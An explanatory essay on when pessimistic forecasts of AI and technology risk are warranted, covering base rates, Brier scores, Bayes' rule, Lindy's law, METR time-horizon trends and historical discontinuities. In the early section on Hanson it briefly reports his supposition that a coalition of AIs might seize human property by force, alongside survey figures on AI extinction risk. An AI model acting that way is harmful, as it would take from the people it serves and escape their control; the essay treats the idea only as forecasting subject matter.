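# When pessimistic forecasts of technology risk are warranted, and whether AI is judged by the same standard as other technologies

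## What does it mean to say that a pessimistic forecast is warranted?

A forecast of technology risk gives the probability that a technology will do serious harm within some period, and it is pessimistic if that probability is high. Published estimates of the chance that artificial intelligence (AI) wipes out humanity range from zero to nearly 100 percent. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong*, an essay critical of such figures, cites roughly 95 to 100 percent from the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, 10 to 20 percent from the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, zero from the investor Marc Andreessen, and an average of about 14 percent among AI researchers in surveys. Many people who worry about AI welcome most other technology. Critics reply that people have feared many earlier inventions without much cause, and that anyone who thinks AI is different has to prove it.

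In *AI risk, again* (March 2023), the economist Robin Hanson responded to people who said that releasing models like ChatGPT was irresponsible because such a system might have killed everyone. Hanson granted that an AI takeover was logically possible, but he was disappointed that so many people thought it likely when it was so unlike anything in prior experience.

In a forum discussion of Hanson's statement, one commenter turned this into an argument from the record of past predictions. People had predicted that hundreds or perhaps thousands of technologies would make things worse, and nearly all of those predictions had proved exaggerated or false. If that trend continued, the fears about AI would very probably come to nothing too. Sceptics asked whether the commenter had a comprehensive list of the technologies and predictions. They replied that people have also wrongly predicted that inventions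 would improve life or amount to little, and that technically able people who like technology and know this one well might have a better record than the public. The conclusion also depends on which trend one extends, and working out which trends are fundamental and which merely follow from them takes a model of the case, not just the past record.

The commenter expected that, if trends continued, AI or another technology of equally general use would permanently take 30 to 50 percent of jobs or more. So the commenter was extending one trend to predict enormous change and another to predict no catastrophe.

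### Four claims in one dispute

Arguments about AI risk tend to run together four claims:

1. AI will keep improving fast.
2. It will do great harm, with some stated probability.
3. The evidence justifies that probability.
4. The probability justifies costly precautions.

Someone can be sure that AI will keep improving fast and still expect no great harm, because firms whose systems misbehave lose customers and pay damages. Hanson is close to this position. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, which disputes his conclusions, quotes him as expecting the world economy to go through a transition of about a decade, sometime in the next few centuries, and then perhaps to double every few months or faster, compared with about every fifteen years now. Yet his 2023 Quillette essay, *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?*, argues that the organisations that make and use AIs mostly bear the cost of their failures,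 and so have good reason to test and monitor them. He allowed that a coalition of AIs might seize human property by force, as might any coalition that thought itself strong enough at the time.

Now suppose she changes her mind about harm. She has a strong feeling that something will go badly wrong and, when pressed, puts the chance at 20 percent. When a colleague asks what that figure rests on, she has no data and no worked-out account of how the disaster would happen. She believes the forecast but concedes that the evidence does not justify it. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) object on these grounds to quoting such figures at all. They point out that if they announced an 80 percent chance of aliens landing within ten years, nobody would take the number seriously without asking for the evidence.

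Suppose, finally, that she arrives at 5 percent, with reasons that would satisfy a careful colleague. She may still oppose a ban on releasing AI models openly because she thinks it would impose large burdens and prevent little harm. Narayanan and Kapoor also object on political grounds, arguing that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, especially when the burdens fall unevenly. Their standard applies to government policy, so a forecast could fail it and still be the best available estimate.

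Calling a pessimistic forecast warranted means only that the evidence supports it. An argument against a moratorium on AI research doesn't affect that claim, and neither does a chart of rapid progress.

### The record of similar cases

The record of similar cases is one source of evidence for a forecast. In *Beware the ‘inside view’*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman explained why, using a misjudgment of his own. In the 1970s he assembled a team to write a textbook on judgment and decision making for Israeli high schools. After about a year of Friday meetings, the team had a detailed outline and a couple of chapters, and thought it was making good progress. Kahneman asked everyone to write down privately how long it would take to finish the draft. The estimates ranged from one and a half to two and a half years.

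He then asked Seymour Fox, the team's expert on curricula, how other teams had fared from the same point. About 40 percent of the teams that Fox could recall had never finished, and he knew of none among the rest that had taken less than seven years or more than ten. Kahneman asked how his own team compared. Fox, whose own estimate had been as hopeful as everyone else's, rated it slightly below average. *Kahneman's Planning Anecdote* reproduces an earlier telling by Kahneman and Dan Lovallo, in which nobody questioned whether the figures applied to them. The team carried on. The book took eight more years, and by then the ministry's enthusiasm had faded. No school ever used it.

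The other curriculum teams are a reference class, the set of past cases from which a forecaster takes a base rate. A base rate is how often an outcome occurred among those cases, and here the base rate of failure was 40 percent. Forecasting from such a record is called taking the outside view. The estimates on the slips of paper came from the inside view, which means forecasting from the causes at work in the case itself, such as the plan, the people and the pace so far. Kahneman's team had extrapolated from its early chapters, which were easier than the later ones and were written when enthusiasm was at its peak. Nobody had allowed for the divorces, illnesses and bureaucratic crises to come, because each was too improbable to plan for, even though something of the kind was likely to happen.

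Kahneman starts from the base rate and adjusts the estimate for other facts. In his example, someone who knows only that a woman lives in New York should guess that her height is the average for women in the city, and should guess higher after learning that her son is the starting center of his high school basketball team. *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (Kokotajlo, 2019) reports the same advice, to start with the outside view and then adjust, from Philip Tetlock, whose team won a forecasting tournament run by the American intelligence research agency IARPA. People can disagree about which reference class to use, and Kahneman, in an interview quoted in Conversable Economist's *Reference Class Forecasting* (2023), suggested trying several.

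The term "outside view" has since spread to much looser kinds of reasoning. In *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021), Kokotajlo complained that people now use it for extending a trend, deferring to a crowd and even feeling that an idea sounds like science fiction, and that all of these uses benefit from the reputation of reference-class forecasting. One reviewer defended the broader usage as a helpful habit of mind. But the evidence from Tetlock's tournaments concerns comparison with similar cases, so it does not support relying on a feeling that an idea is strange.

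By that measure, the argument about hundreds of failed warnings only resembles an outside view, because the commenter offered no cases. Fox's survey was informal, as Kahneman admits, but Fox had particular teams in mind and could say how each had ended. Another difference is that Kahneman's team was too hopeful about its own project and the base rate made its forecast gloomier, while the sceptics in the AI dispute use a base rate to make other people's forecasts less gloomy. The textbook story is good evidence that planners overlook what can go wrong, but it does not show that people who reason in detail about somebody else's technology see too much danger in it.

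### Grading a forecaster

With enough forecasts, one can also test a forecaster's calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. A forecaster who says 17 percent on hundreds of occasions is well calibrated at 17 percent if the event follows about 17 percent of the time. Kolassa's *The Brier score and its decomposition* gives a table of 64 forecasts in which the match is uneven. Of the 12 events given a probability of 75 percent, 9 happened, an exact match, but 2 of the 8 events given a probability of zero also happened.

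The commonest single grade is the Brier score. Glenn Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, devised it at the United States Weather Bureau because forecasters were shading their forecasts to suit the grading system. In its usual modern form, one writes 1 for an event that happens and 0 for one that does not, subtracts this outcome from the stated probability, squares the difference, and averages over all the forecasts. Lower is better. Here are three invented forecasts:

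| Event | Stated probability | Outcome | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain on Saturday | 0.9 | 1 | (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 |
| The morning train is late | 0.6 | 1 | (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16 |
| The home team wins | 0.2 | 0 | (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04 |

The errors add up to 0.21, so the score is 0.21 / 3 = 0.07. Someone who answers 50 percent to everything scores 0.25. (Brier's own version adds the squared error for the event's not happening, which doubles every figure and gives a scale from 0 to 2.)

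A forecaster who bluffed by replacing these numbers with 1, 1 and 0 would have got a perfect score of zero, but over a longer run bluffing gives a worse score. Suppose the train is late on 60 mornings in 100. A forecaster who says 0.6 each day averages 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24, and one who says 1 each day averages 0.40. Brier remarked that a forecaster who puts down only zeros and ones without the skill to back them is "fooling nobody but himself".

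Good calibration alone requires little skill. In Brier's own example, rain fell on 3 occasions out of 10. A forecaster who said 30 percent every time would have been perfectly calibrated and would have scored 0.42 on the scale from 0 to 2. The actual forecasts generally gave higher probabilities of rain on the occasions when it rained, and they received a better score of 0.19.

Judging forecasters by their scores takes many forecasts. Suppose one person puts the chance of an AI disaster by some date at 10 percent and another puts it at 1 percent. If the date passes safely, their squared errors are 0.01 and 0.0001, so the second forecaster scores better. If the disaster happens, the errors are 0.81 and about 0.98, so the first scores better. In either case, we can't tell from the result alone whose estimate had better grounds.

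### How far evidence should move a forecast

Bayes' rule gives the size of the adjustment from a base rate. Its handiest form uses odds, the probability that a hypothesis is true divided by the probability that it is false:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds before the new evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds after it. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. Kokotajlo lists attention to this ratio among Tetlock's rules for aspiring forecasters.

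Suppose, using made-up figures, that 5 out of 100 new technologies cause a disaster, and that engineers raise an alarm for 4 of those 5 and for 19 of the 95 harmless ones. The prior odds of disaster for the next technology are 5 to 95, or 1 to 19. Engineers flag 80 percent of dangerous technologies and 20 percent of harmless ones, so the likelihood ratio of an alarm is 4. Multiplying the prior odds by 4 gives odds of 4 to 19 after an alarm, which is a probability of 4/23, or about 17 percent.

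Of those 23 alarms, 19 were false, yet an alarm raises the probability of disaster from 5 to 17 percent. So the commenter could be right that most warnings are false and still be wrong to dismiss the next one. An alarm's value as evidence depends on how much more often people raise it about dangerous technologies than about harmless ones. If the engineers had also raised it for 80 percent of the harmless ones, the likelihood ratio would be 1 and the alarm would carry no information. To show whether warnings are informative, a list would therefore have to include the technologies that nobody warned about.

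The formula also separates disagreements about the base rate from disagreements about the evidence. Someone who starts from odds of 1 to 999 and accepts the same likelihood ratio of 4 ends at 4 to 999, or about 0.4 percent. That person gives the alarm the same weight as the person at 17 percent but starts from a lower base rate. Others may agree on the base rate but disagree about how strongly the facts about AI point to danger. In the forum exchange, the argument from failed warnings was about the prior odds. One reply argued that a judgment about a technology should rest mainly on facts about that technology, which is a claim about the likelihood ratio.

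A forecast can fail on either count and still come true. Fox's range of seven to ten years included the actual eight, but Kahneman calls that accuracy a fluke which should not count as evidence for the outside view. The Cosmos Institute calls an estimate that matches reality by luck a "Gettier probability", after the philosophers' cases of beliefs that are true and justified, but not true because of the justification. It argues that every probability of extinction from AI is a Gettier probability, because only the catastrophe itself could correct the number. That seems too strong, because people can examine what went into the number even though nobody can grade the number itself. A forecaster who learns that the base rate was wrong, or that a harmless system was just as likely to produce the alarming evidence, ought to change the number. The criticism does apply to a forecaster whose number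 would have been the same whatever the evidence.

Suppose a member of Kahneman's team had written "eight years" on his slip because he disliked his colleagues. His forecast would have been the most accurate in the room, but nobody would have had reason to believe it. Fox's answer deserved belief even if the team had finished in three years. Someone who is certain of an AI disaster because of a film, or certain that there will be none because the last scare passed without harm, likewise gives others no reason to believe the forecast, even if it turns out to be right.

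## When should a trend be expected to continue, and when to break?

Forecasts of harm from AI usually start from a forecast that AI capabilities will keep improving at roughly their recent pace. A common reply is that every exponential curve eventually bends into an S-shape, or sigmoid. That is true, because nothing can grow forever, but it doesn't tell us when the curve will bend. An epidemic grows exponentially until it runs short of people to infect. The airspeed record rose through three or four generations of engine, then stuck at about 3,500 kilometres per hour. Both examples come from Scott Alexander's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (2026), an essay on what to expect from a trend when nobody understands it well enough to predict when it will end.

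### Trends with unknown causes

Alexander's default is Lindy's Law, which takes its name from a New York delicatessen where comedians used to guess how long shows would run. A process that has lasted some time should last about as long again. In exact form, if a trend has lasted t years, the chance that it lasts at least s more is

t / (t + s)

If an observer comes upon a trend at a random moment in its life, the chance that it lasts at least s more years is t/(t + s), where t is the number of years it has already lasted. The fraction of the trend's life already over is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The trend lasts at least s more years exactly when that fraction is t/(t + s) or less, which has probability t/(t + s).

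Alexander imagines walking past a geyser with a sign giving the time of its last eruption. If it last erupted ten minutes ago, the rule gives a 60/70 (86 percent) chance that it erupts again within the next hour. If it last erupted 100,000 years ago, the chance is about one in 880 million.

Alexander counts seven years for AI, since most people date the present era of rapid scaling from 2019. The chance that the trend lasts at least two more years is 7/(7 + 2), or about 78 percent, and the chance that it ends sooner is 22 percent. The same formula gives a 90 percent range of about four months to 133 years, with a 5 percent chance that the trend ends before that range and a 5 percent chance that it outlasts it. The median is seven more years, although Alexander writes that the trend should continue that long "on average." The mean is infinite because the chance of a very long run shrinks so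 slowly. The formula still gives a 1 percent chance of at least 693 more years.

Few people want to plan around a range like that, and it rests on two assumptions that can easily be wrong. The rule assumes that we observe a trend at a random moment in its life, but people examine trends once they have become remarkable, and it is hard to say whether that tends to happen early or late. It also assumes that the observer has no idea how long such things usually last. Applied to a woman of 80, it gives her an even chance of reaching 160, because it ignores what we know about human lifespans. One critic of Alexander's argument pointed out that a driver who has covered 100 metres and sees a wall 10 metres ahead should not expect to cover another 100.

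The estimate also depends on when the trend began. If it began with the deep learning boom of about 2012, it was 14 years old when Alexander wrote, and the chance of its ending within two years falls to 13 percent. But *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of the AI measurements discussed below, finds recent growth of about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. If a new trend began in 2024, it was only two years old, and the chance of its ending within two more years is 50 percent.

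Both people are looking at the same history, but they define the trend differently, and the formula doesn't specify which definition to use. AI could keep getting better for decades even if it stops improving tenfold a year next spring.

### How much deviation makes a break?

The Lindy rule treats a trend as either continuing or over, but real data fluctuate. A trend break is a lasting departure, up or down, from the path expected from past data. A forecaster needs to know how far an unbroken trend would vary by chance to recognise a break.

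Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked this out for the costs of 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, beer and a long list of industrial chemicals. The usual way to extend an exponential trend is to draw a straight line through the logarithms of the data. That treats a bad year as a blip, after which the technology returns to the line. Farmer and Lafond used a random walk with drift instead:

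log cost this year = log cost last year + drift + random shock

Here a bad year is a permanent loss, because the next year starts from wherever this one ended. The best forecast is still that the average past rate will continue, but the errors pile up. If a forecaster estimates the drift from the last m yearly changes and looks τ years ahead, the expected squared error, in units of the estimated variance of the yearly changes, is

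(m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

Inside the brackets, the τ comes from accumulating shocks, and the τ²/m comes from misjudging the drift, an error whose effect grows with each year of the forecast. The factor in front allows for estimating the noise from few data. With five yearly changes as data, the typical error is about 1.5 times the yearly noise one year ahead and nearly 8 times ten years ahead.

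To test the formula, they made more than 6,000 forecasts from past dates, using only the data available at each date, and compared them with what happened. Squared errors grew with the horizon roughly as predicted, but they were about twice as large, because good and bad years tend to come in runs. Once the model allowed for this correlation between years, it matched the errors well up to 20 years ahead.

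Solar panels show what this means in practice. Their price fell about 10 percent a year over 33 years, with yearly noise of about 15 percent. Putting those figures into the corrected formula gives the following ranges, with the 2013 price set at 100:

| Years after 2013 | Price if the trend holds exactly | Range within two standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 67 to 123 |
| 5 | 61 | 24 to 156 |
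| 10 | 37 | 9 to 158 |
| 17 | 18 | 2 to 144 |

By the usual convention, only a price outside the range in the last column would count as evidence of a break, so prices could have stayed flat for ten years without counting as one. Farmer and Lafond estimated a chance of about 5 percent that solar panels would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013. They also found that technologies that improved faster improved less steadily, so it should take a larger deviation to conclude that a fast trend has ended.

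Their data include some real breaks, which they did not model separately. They concluded that breaks were not large or common enough to make forecasting useless. I would discount that conclusion a little, because they began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen over the whole record, including nuclear electricity, whose cost rose. A forecaster in the past could not have known which ones to drop. At the longest horizons, progress in the remaining 53 was also slightly slower than forecast.

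*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that accounting for a possible cause of falling costs improved forecasts only slightly. It compared simple extrapolation in time with Wright's law, a popular rule that ties the fall in cost to the total quantity produced so far. When one method missed badly, the other usually missed in the same direction.

### Breaks called too early, and one that physics could date

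Forecasters have often predicted breaks in trends that then continued. Successive editions of the *World Energy Outlook* projected that yearly additions of solar power would level off, but the additions kept growing each time. United Nations demographers have repeatedly projected that falling birth rates would soon level off in countries where they then kept falling. South Korea's birth rate may finally have begun to rise, but Colombia's and Chile's are still falling.

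Alexander picked these cases because the forecasters got them wrong, so we can't use them to estimate how often a predicted break doesn't happen. Trends that did break are also easy to find. World population grew exponentially for a long time, but its growth rate peaked about 60 years ago, and the total has since risen roughly linearly, by about a billion every twelve years. A forecast made in 2009 that extended Spain's past economic growth over the next decade would also have been badly wrong.

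Some trends have a limit that can be calculated in advance. Moore's law, in its original sense, says that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. If the chip stays the same size, the width of each part has to halve every four years. In 1995 the smallest parts on commercial chips were about 350 nanometres wide, and the pattern of atoms in a silicon crystal repeats about every half nanometre. Shrinking the parts to that width would take between nine and ten halvings, or just under 40 years. So an engineer in 1995 could have predicted that the shrinking would stop by the early 2030s, and that practical difficulties would stop it sooner.

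That argument is about the width of a transistor. The future cost of computing also depends on whether stacked chips or more specialised designs could take over when transistors stop shrinking. People who trust trend lines argue that this happens repeatedly: critics correctly identify the limit of the current method, but then a new method appears and the quantity that matters keeps growing. If so, a long exponential trend is a series of S-curves, one for each method.

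Nothing guarantees that the next S-curve will arrive in time to continue the trend. AI has gone through two "winters", from 1974 to 1980 and from 1987 to 2000, when funding and interest fell. But a defender of trend lines replied that both winters are hard to find on a graph of how well computers played chess.

### The time-horizon plot

The most disputed trend line in AI comes from METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how it is made. Skilled people attempt software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks against the clock, and the average of the successful times (a geometric mean) becomes the length of the task. Where there are no reliable times, experts estimate the length. Each AI then attempts each task several times, and METR fits a curve to its successes and failures:

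chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the length of the task, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50 percent, so h is the AI's 50 percent time horizon. METR plots each AI's horizon on a logarithmic scale against its release date, so exponential growth appears as a straight line. In its first report, in March 2025, METR found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

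The two hours in a two-hour horizon are the time a competent newcomer would need for the task, not the time the AI spends on it. AIs usually finish much faster than people do. The tasks are also self-contained and can be scored by a computer, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the AI can do any two-hour job. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

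METR rejected an S-curve because it saw no sign of slowing, and because the early part of an S-curve looks so much like an exponential that tiny changes in the data greatly shift the projected ceiling. Ge, Bastani and Bastani disagreed in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (9 February 2026). They fitted an S-curve to 15 leading models, ending with GPT-5.1 Codex Max, and found that growth had already passed its steepest point on 6 June 2025.

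A sigmoid of this kind reaches half its ceiling at its steepest point. GPT-5 came out two months after the date of that point, so if the curve passed close to GPT-5's horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, half the ceiling was below that, and no AI would ever get much beyond four and a half hours. METR had already measured Claude Opus 4.5, which was not in the paper's data, at around 4 hours 49 minutes (*Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50% time horizon of around 4 hrs 49*). Eleven days after the paper's date, METR added Claude Opus 4.6, with a horizon later corrected to 11 hours 59 minutes. On METR's best estimates, the simple sigmoid was wrong within two weeks of the paper's date.

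The curve had fitted the earlier data much better than METR's exponential, with an average squared error of 27 compared with 340. But Ge and colleagues measured errors in the horizon itself, while METR fits its line to the horizon's logarithm. On Ge and colleagues' measure, a 20 percent error on GPT-5 counts more than forty times as much as predicting a horizon of zero for GPT-4, whose actual horizon was four minutes. A curve can therefore do well by following the last few points. They acknowledged that the comparison was unfair and that they had tested every curve on the data used to fit it. They said they aimed to show how fragile the exponential forecast was. The version they presented at the ICML conference in 2026 has a firmer title, *AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*.

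The scores of early 2026 do not refute the paper's second model, which multiplies two sigmoids, one for the underlying language model and one for the "reasoning" that companies began to train into their models in 2024. On this account, growth in the underlying model had slowed by late 2024, and reasoning took over as the source of progress. The projection stays close to METR's until about July 2026 and then flattens. METR's plot ends in May 2026 with an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, so it has no data from the period when the two forecasts differ. METR also warned at the time that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. A stack of S-curves keeps rising only if new curves are added, and Ge and colleagues say that everything depends on whether another breakthrough as large as reasoning comes along, which only knowledge of the field can answer.

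### How solid are the points on the plot?

The latest data points matter most in an argument about whether a trend has broken, and they are the least certain. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) enlarged the set of tasks from 170 to 228 and doubled the number lasting eight hours or more, but only to 31. With this change, the top of the confidence interval for Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times, which is still a wide margin.

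METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) shows how much time horizon estimates vary under different reasonable assumptions. Excluding public tasks cuts Opus 4.6's horizon by 40 percent, to 7 hours 11 minutes, mostly because of a handful of machine learning tasks on which it did very well. Anthropic, the model's developer, told METR that it had not trained on them. Errors in the estimated lengths of tasks may have inflated the best models' horizons by roughly 30 percent, though the correction could be anywhere from zero to 60 percent.

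When METR changed Opus 4.6's record so that it never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes, the model's estimated horizon dropped from 12 hours to 9, even though the changed record was better than the real one. Without the stray failures on easy tasks, the fitted curve fell more steeply and crossed the 50 percent line at a shorter task length.

None of this invalidates the trend. On an exponential trend, an error in a measured value is equivalent to an error in its date. If horizons double every seven months, cutting a model's horizon by 40 percent moves it back about five months on the trend. That is a large error for judging whether progress sped up last quarter, but a fairly small one for assessing the whole trend since 2019.

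In October 2026 the statisticians Nguyen and Fithian, in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AIs on the 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. An AI that goes from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one has therefore made a much smaller advance than one that goes from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold jumps and look the same on the plot. Their model predicted results on unseen tasks better than METR's.

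They did not challenge the exponential growth. When they plotted a measure of ability that doesn't directly use hours, rescaled to fit METR's chart, the points almost exactly matched METR's. So the steady growth seems real, but it is less clear what a given number of hours means. Nobody knows how difficulty increases with length for tasks longer than about 30 hours, the longest in the current set. If that relationship flattens or steepens, the plotted line could bend even if the AIs kept improving at the same rate.

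### Upward breaks

People can call an acceleration too early, just as they can call a slowdown too early. *METR Time Horizons* reports tenfold yearly growth, which would be an upward break, with horizons doubling about every three and a half months instead of every seven. The proposed cause is the rapid expansion of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. The pace should slow in 2026 or 2027, once this training takes up a sizeable share of companies' computing and can no longer expand so quickly.

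A further acceleration in early 2026 is harder to establish. On a different index of AI capability, *Over eight months of progress in two* found that growth had sped up by a factor of 1.86 if the change is dated from Opus 4.5, and 4.28 if it is dated from Opus 4.6, the next model in the series. An analyst who picks the date after seeing the data can therefore get very different answers. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, judged that it was too early to tell.

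Even so, most people who were surprised in this period had expected too little progress. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR researcher revisits the forecasts she made on 14 January for all of 2026. A month later, her software engineering forecasts already seemed much too conservative to her.

### When several curves fit

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story in which AI becomes superintelligent within about two years. The story drew on a statistical forecast of when AI would be able to do an AI researcher's coding far faster and more cheaply than people. A computational physicist who worked through the code objected that the result depended heavily on the forecasters' choice of curve, and that they had given little reason for that choice.

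The forecasters gave about 40 percent of their probability to a curve on which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10 percent less time than the one before. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, the next 4.05, the next about 3.6, and so on. An endless series of this kind has a finite sum:

4.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 45 months

On this curve, the time horizon becomes infinite in less than four years, whatever its starting value. When someone started the simulation at 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes, the most common arrival date was still in 2026, though the median moved later, to 2035. The physicist accepted that such a curve might work as an approximation over a short period. But it needs a good argument to support it, and one argument given, that companies now release models sooner after training them, actually implies slower growth.

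The physicist then fitted this accelerating curve and a gentler one to METR's data. Both had three adjustable numbers and fitted about equally well. The accelerating curve reached an infinite horizon by 2030, while the gentler one gave a horizon of a few months. With a few more assumptions about which data points to trust, six such curves put the arrival of superhuman coders anywhere from within a year to never.

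The *AI 2027* team accepted several of the corrections and paid the physicist a $500 bounty. One of the forecasters had meanwhile revised the model and moved his median to 2030. The team still thought superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility, and asked what better model people should use. The physicist declined to offer one and recommended plans that would work in very different futures. That is sensible advice, but even cautious planners need probabilities to decide which futures are likely enough to prepare for.

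Both here and in the sigmoid paper, the forecast adds a bend to a short data series, upwards in one case and downwards in the other. The data could not determine how sharp the bend should be, so each forecast came mostly from the assumed bend.

### Who has to give reasons?

Alexander thinks the burden of proof is on anyone who says AI will never reach some dangerous level. They should either model what drives AI progress and say where existing models go wrong, or explain why the Lindy rule is not the right default.

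His critics answer that a trend line without a causal explanation is hardly evidence. One of them points to Anthropic's annual revenue, which grew about 300-fold in three years, from $100 million to $30 billion. At that rate it would reach $9 trillion in three more years and $2.7 quadrillion in six, about 24 times the output of the world economy. People reject that forecast because they know something about the limits on a company's sales. The critic argues that they forget to ask about limits when the subject is technical enough.

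The warning is fair, but the Lindy rule doesn't support that forecast either. It gives a three-year-old trend only a one-in-three chance of lasting six more years, even without considering the size of the world economy. Simple extrapolation has also beaten many individual forecasters in open competition, so it has some value as a starting point.

The table gives the default probability, under the rule, that the trend will last until the horizon reaches a month of human work (167 hours) or about six years of it (12,000 hours). It assumes that the best AI has a 12-hour horizon, as Opus 4.6 did in early 2026. The probabilities depend on which trend one thinks is running.

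| Target | Doubling every 7 months since 2019 | Tenfold a year since 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| One working month | 76% | 64% |
| Six working years | 55% | 40% |

The faster trend needs less time to reach each target, but it gets lower odds because it is younger. All the figures are middling. A sceptic who puts the chance of reaching six working years at 50 percent is close to the default and needs no special explanation. One who puts it at 2 percent needs a specific cause, such as the limit that the width of an atom sets on shrinking transistors. Someone who puts it at 98 percent needs a cause just as much, such as a reason to think that supplies of computing power, data and new methods will all last long enough.

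*What AI can currently do is not the story* (Erdil, 2025) also argues that extrapolation works well for tasks AIs can already do to some degree and badly for those they can't do at all. In 2012 Robin Hanson asked AI experts how far their fields had come towards human ability in 20 years, and extrapolated from their answers that reaching it would take a century or more. A 2016 table of what AI could do, by the researcher Andrew Ng, mentioned neither programming nor mathematics. For abilities AI doesn't yet have, Erdil prefers to reason from the resources that the human brain and its evolution required. He spread his uncertainty evenly over the orders of magnitude of computing that the search for a good enough algorithm might take. This gave about a 20 percent chance of human-level AI by 2030, which he halved to allow for mistakes in the model. The even spread is also an assumption, as open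 to challenge as the choice of a curve. But his examples do show that extending past progress can lead forecasters to underestimate capability as easily as to overestimate it.

The sharpest challenge to the confident side came from a sceptic in an online debate about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do mental work in general about as well as people. The sceptic said that ten or twenty years ago, any sensible forecast of AGI's arrival would have been spread over many decades. Now many people expect it within ten years. Suppose a forecaster once gave an 80 percent chance that AGI was more than 15 years away and, five years later, gives a 50 percent chance that it is less than 10 years away. Both forecasts refer to the same date, with 20 points of probability originally before it and 80 after it. To make the two sides equal by ruling possibilities out, the forecaster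 must have discarded at least 60 of the 80 points, and the challenge is to say what evidence justified that.

Going from 20% to 50% moves the odds from 1 to 4 up to 1 to 1. By Bayes' rule, that takes a likelihood ratio of 4, the same as the invented engineers' alarm in the previous section. It takes somewhat more if part of the original 20% covered the five years that have since passed without AGI. So the update is not absurd on its face. The forecaster only has to show that what happened in those five years was four times as likely if AGI was near as if it was far off.

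The sceptic's opponent thought this was obvious, and argued that AI agents could already do almost all the mental work that people spend their time on, or were a few doublings of METR's time horizon away from it. The sceptic replied that everyone had been surprised by how much technical work an AI could do without general intelligence. The sceptic added that these systems still needed vastly more examples than a person does to learn something, and that perhaps they mostly reproduced performances found in their training text. The opponent denied this and credited their problem-solving mainly to reinforcement learning. Both agreed that AGI within ten years would be much less likely if the ideas needed to automate scientific discovery were still far off.

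We would expect a steep line on METR's plot if AGI were close. The sceptic thinks the line would look much the same if AIs were getting very good at well-defined software tasks and little else. How much the line should change anyone's mind about whether AGI is close depends on how likely such a line would be in that second case, and more points on the same plot won't settle that.

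## How often has technology jumped ahead of its past trend?

A technology trend that lasts for decades can include discontinuities, which are single advances equal to many years of progress at the earlier rate. If AI improved that way, people would have less time to notice a danger and respond. *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last updated in 2020), by the small research group AI Impacts, tries to count how often discontinuities have occurred in other technologies.

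AI Impacts measured each jump by how many years the same progress would have taken at the earlier rate. Korzekwa (2020), in *Description vs simulated prediction*, illustrates this with suspension bridges. Between 1826 and 1929 the record span grew from 176 to 564 metres, or about 3.8 metres a year. In 1931 the George Washington Bridge in New York beat the record by more than 500 metres, about 130 years of progress at the old rate. The group recorded any jump of ten years or more, and called it large if it reached a hundred. It called a jump robust if its researchers judged by eye that the earlier trend was clear enough that no plausible continuation would have reached the new point.

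### Explosives and ocean crossings

An explosive can be rated by how many kilograms of TNT it takes to match one kilogram of it. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, reports that the highest rating rose from about 0.5 to about 2 over roughly a thousand years. The first nuclear weapons, in 1945, reached about 4,500. AI Impacts estimated that this jump equaled around 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate.

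The size of a jump depends on how one extends the old trend. If explosives had kept quadrupling every thousand years, as they did in going from 0.5 to 2, they would have reached 4,500 after about 5,600 years, which is close to AI Impacts' figure. If they had instead kept adding 1.5 every thousand years, reaching 4,500 would have taken three million years.

Grace suggests several reasons for the leap. Physicists had only recently discovered fission, which releases far more energy than any chemical reaction. The United States spent about $23 billion in 2018 dollars on the bomb. And a chain reaction needs a critical mass of material, so nobody could start with a weak bomb and improve it. Yet AI Impacts found no clear jump in explosive power per dollar.

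Passenger liners had been getting gradually faster for about eighty years when Alcock and Brown made the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in a modified bomber, in 1919. The flight took around 16 hours, at about four times the average speed of the fastest liner. AI Impacts measured this jump in speed as equal to 351 years of progress at the earlier rate.

Aeroplanes had become faster gradually, though. The Wright brothers' machine of 1903 could do about 30 miles an hour, roughly the record average for a liner in 1909. If it had been able to cross the ocean, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships, too little to count as a discontinuity. But the first planes flew only hundreds of feet, and the crossing is about 1,600 miles. Planes gained speed and range over the next 16 years, and the Atlantic record jumped when their range was finally long enough for the crossing,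 because all the speed they had gained counted at once.

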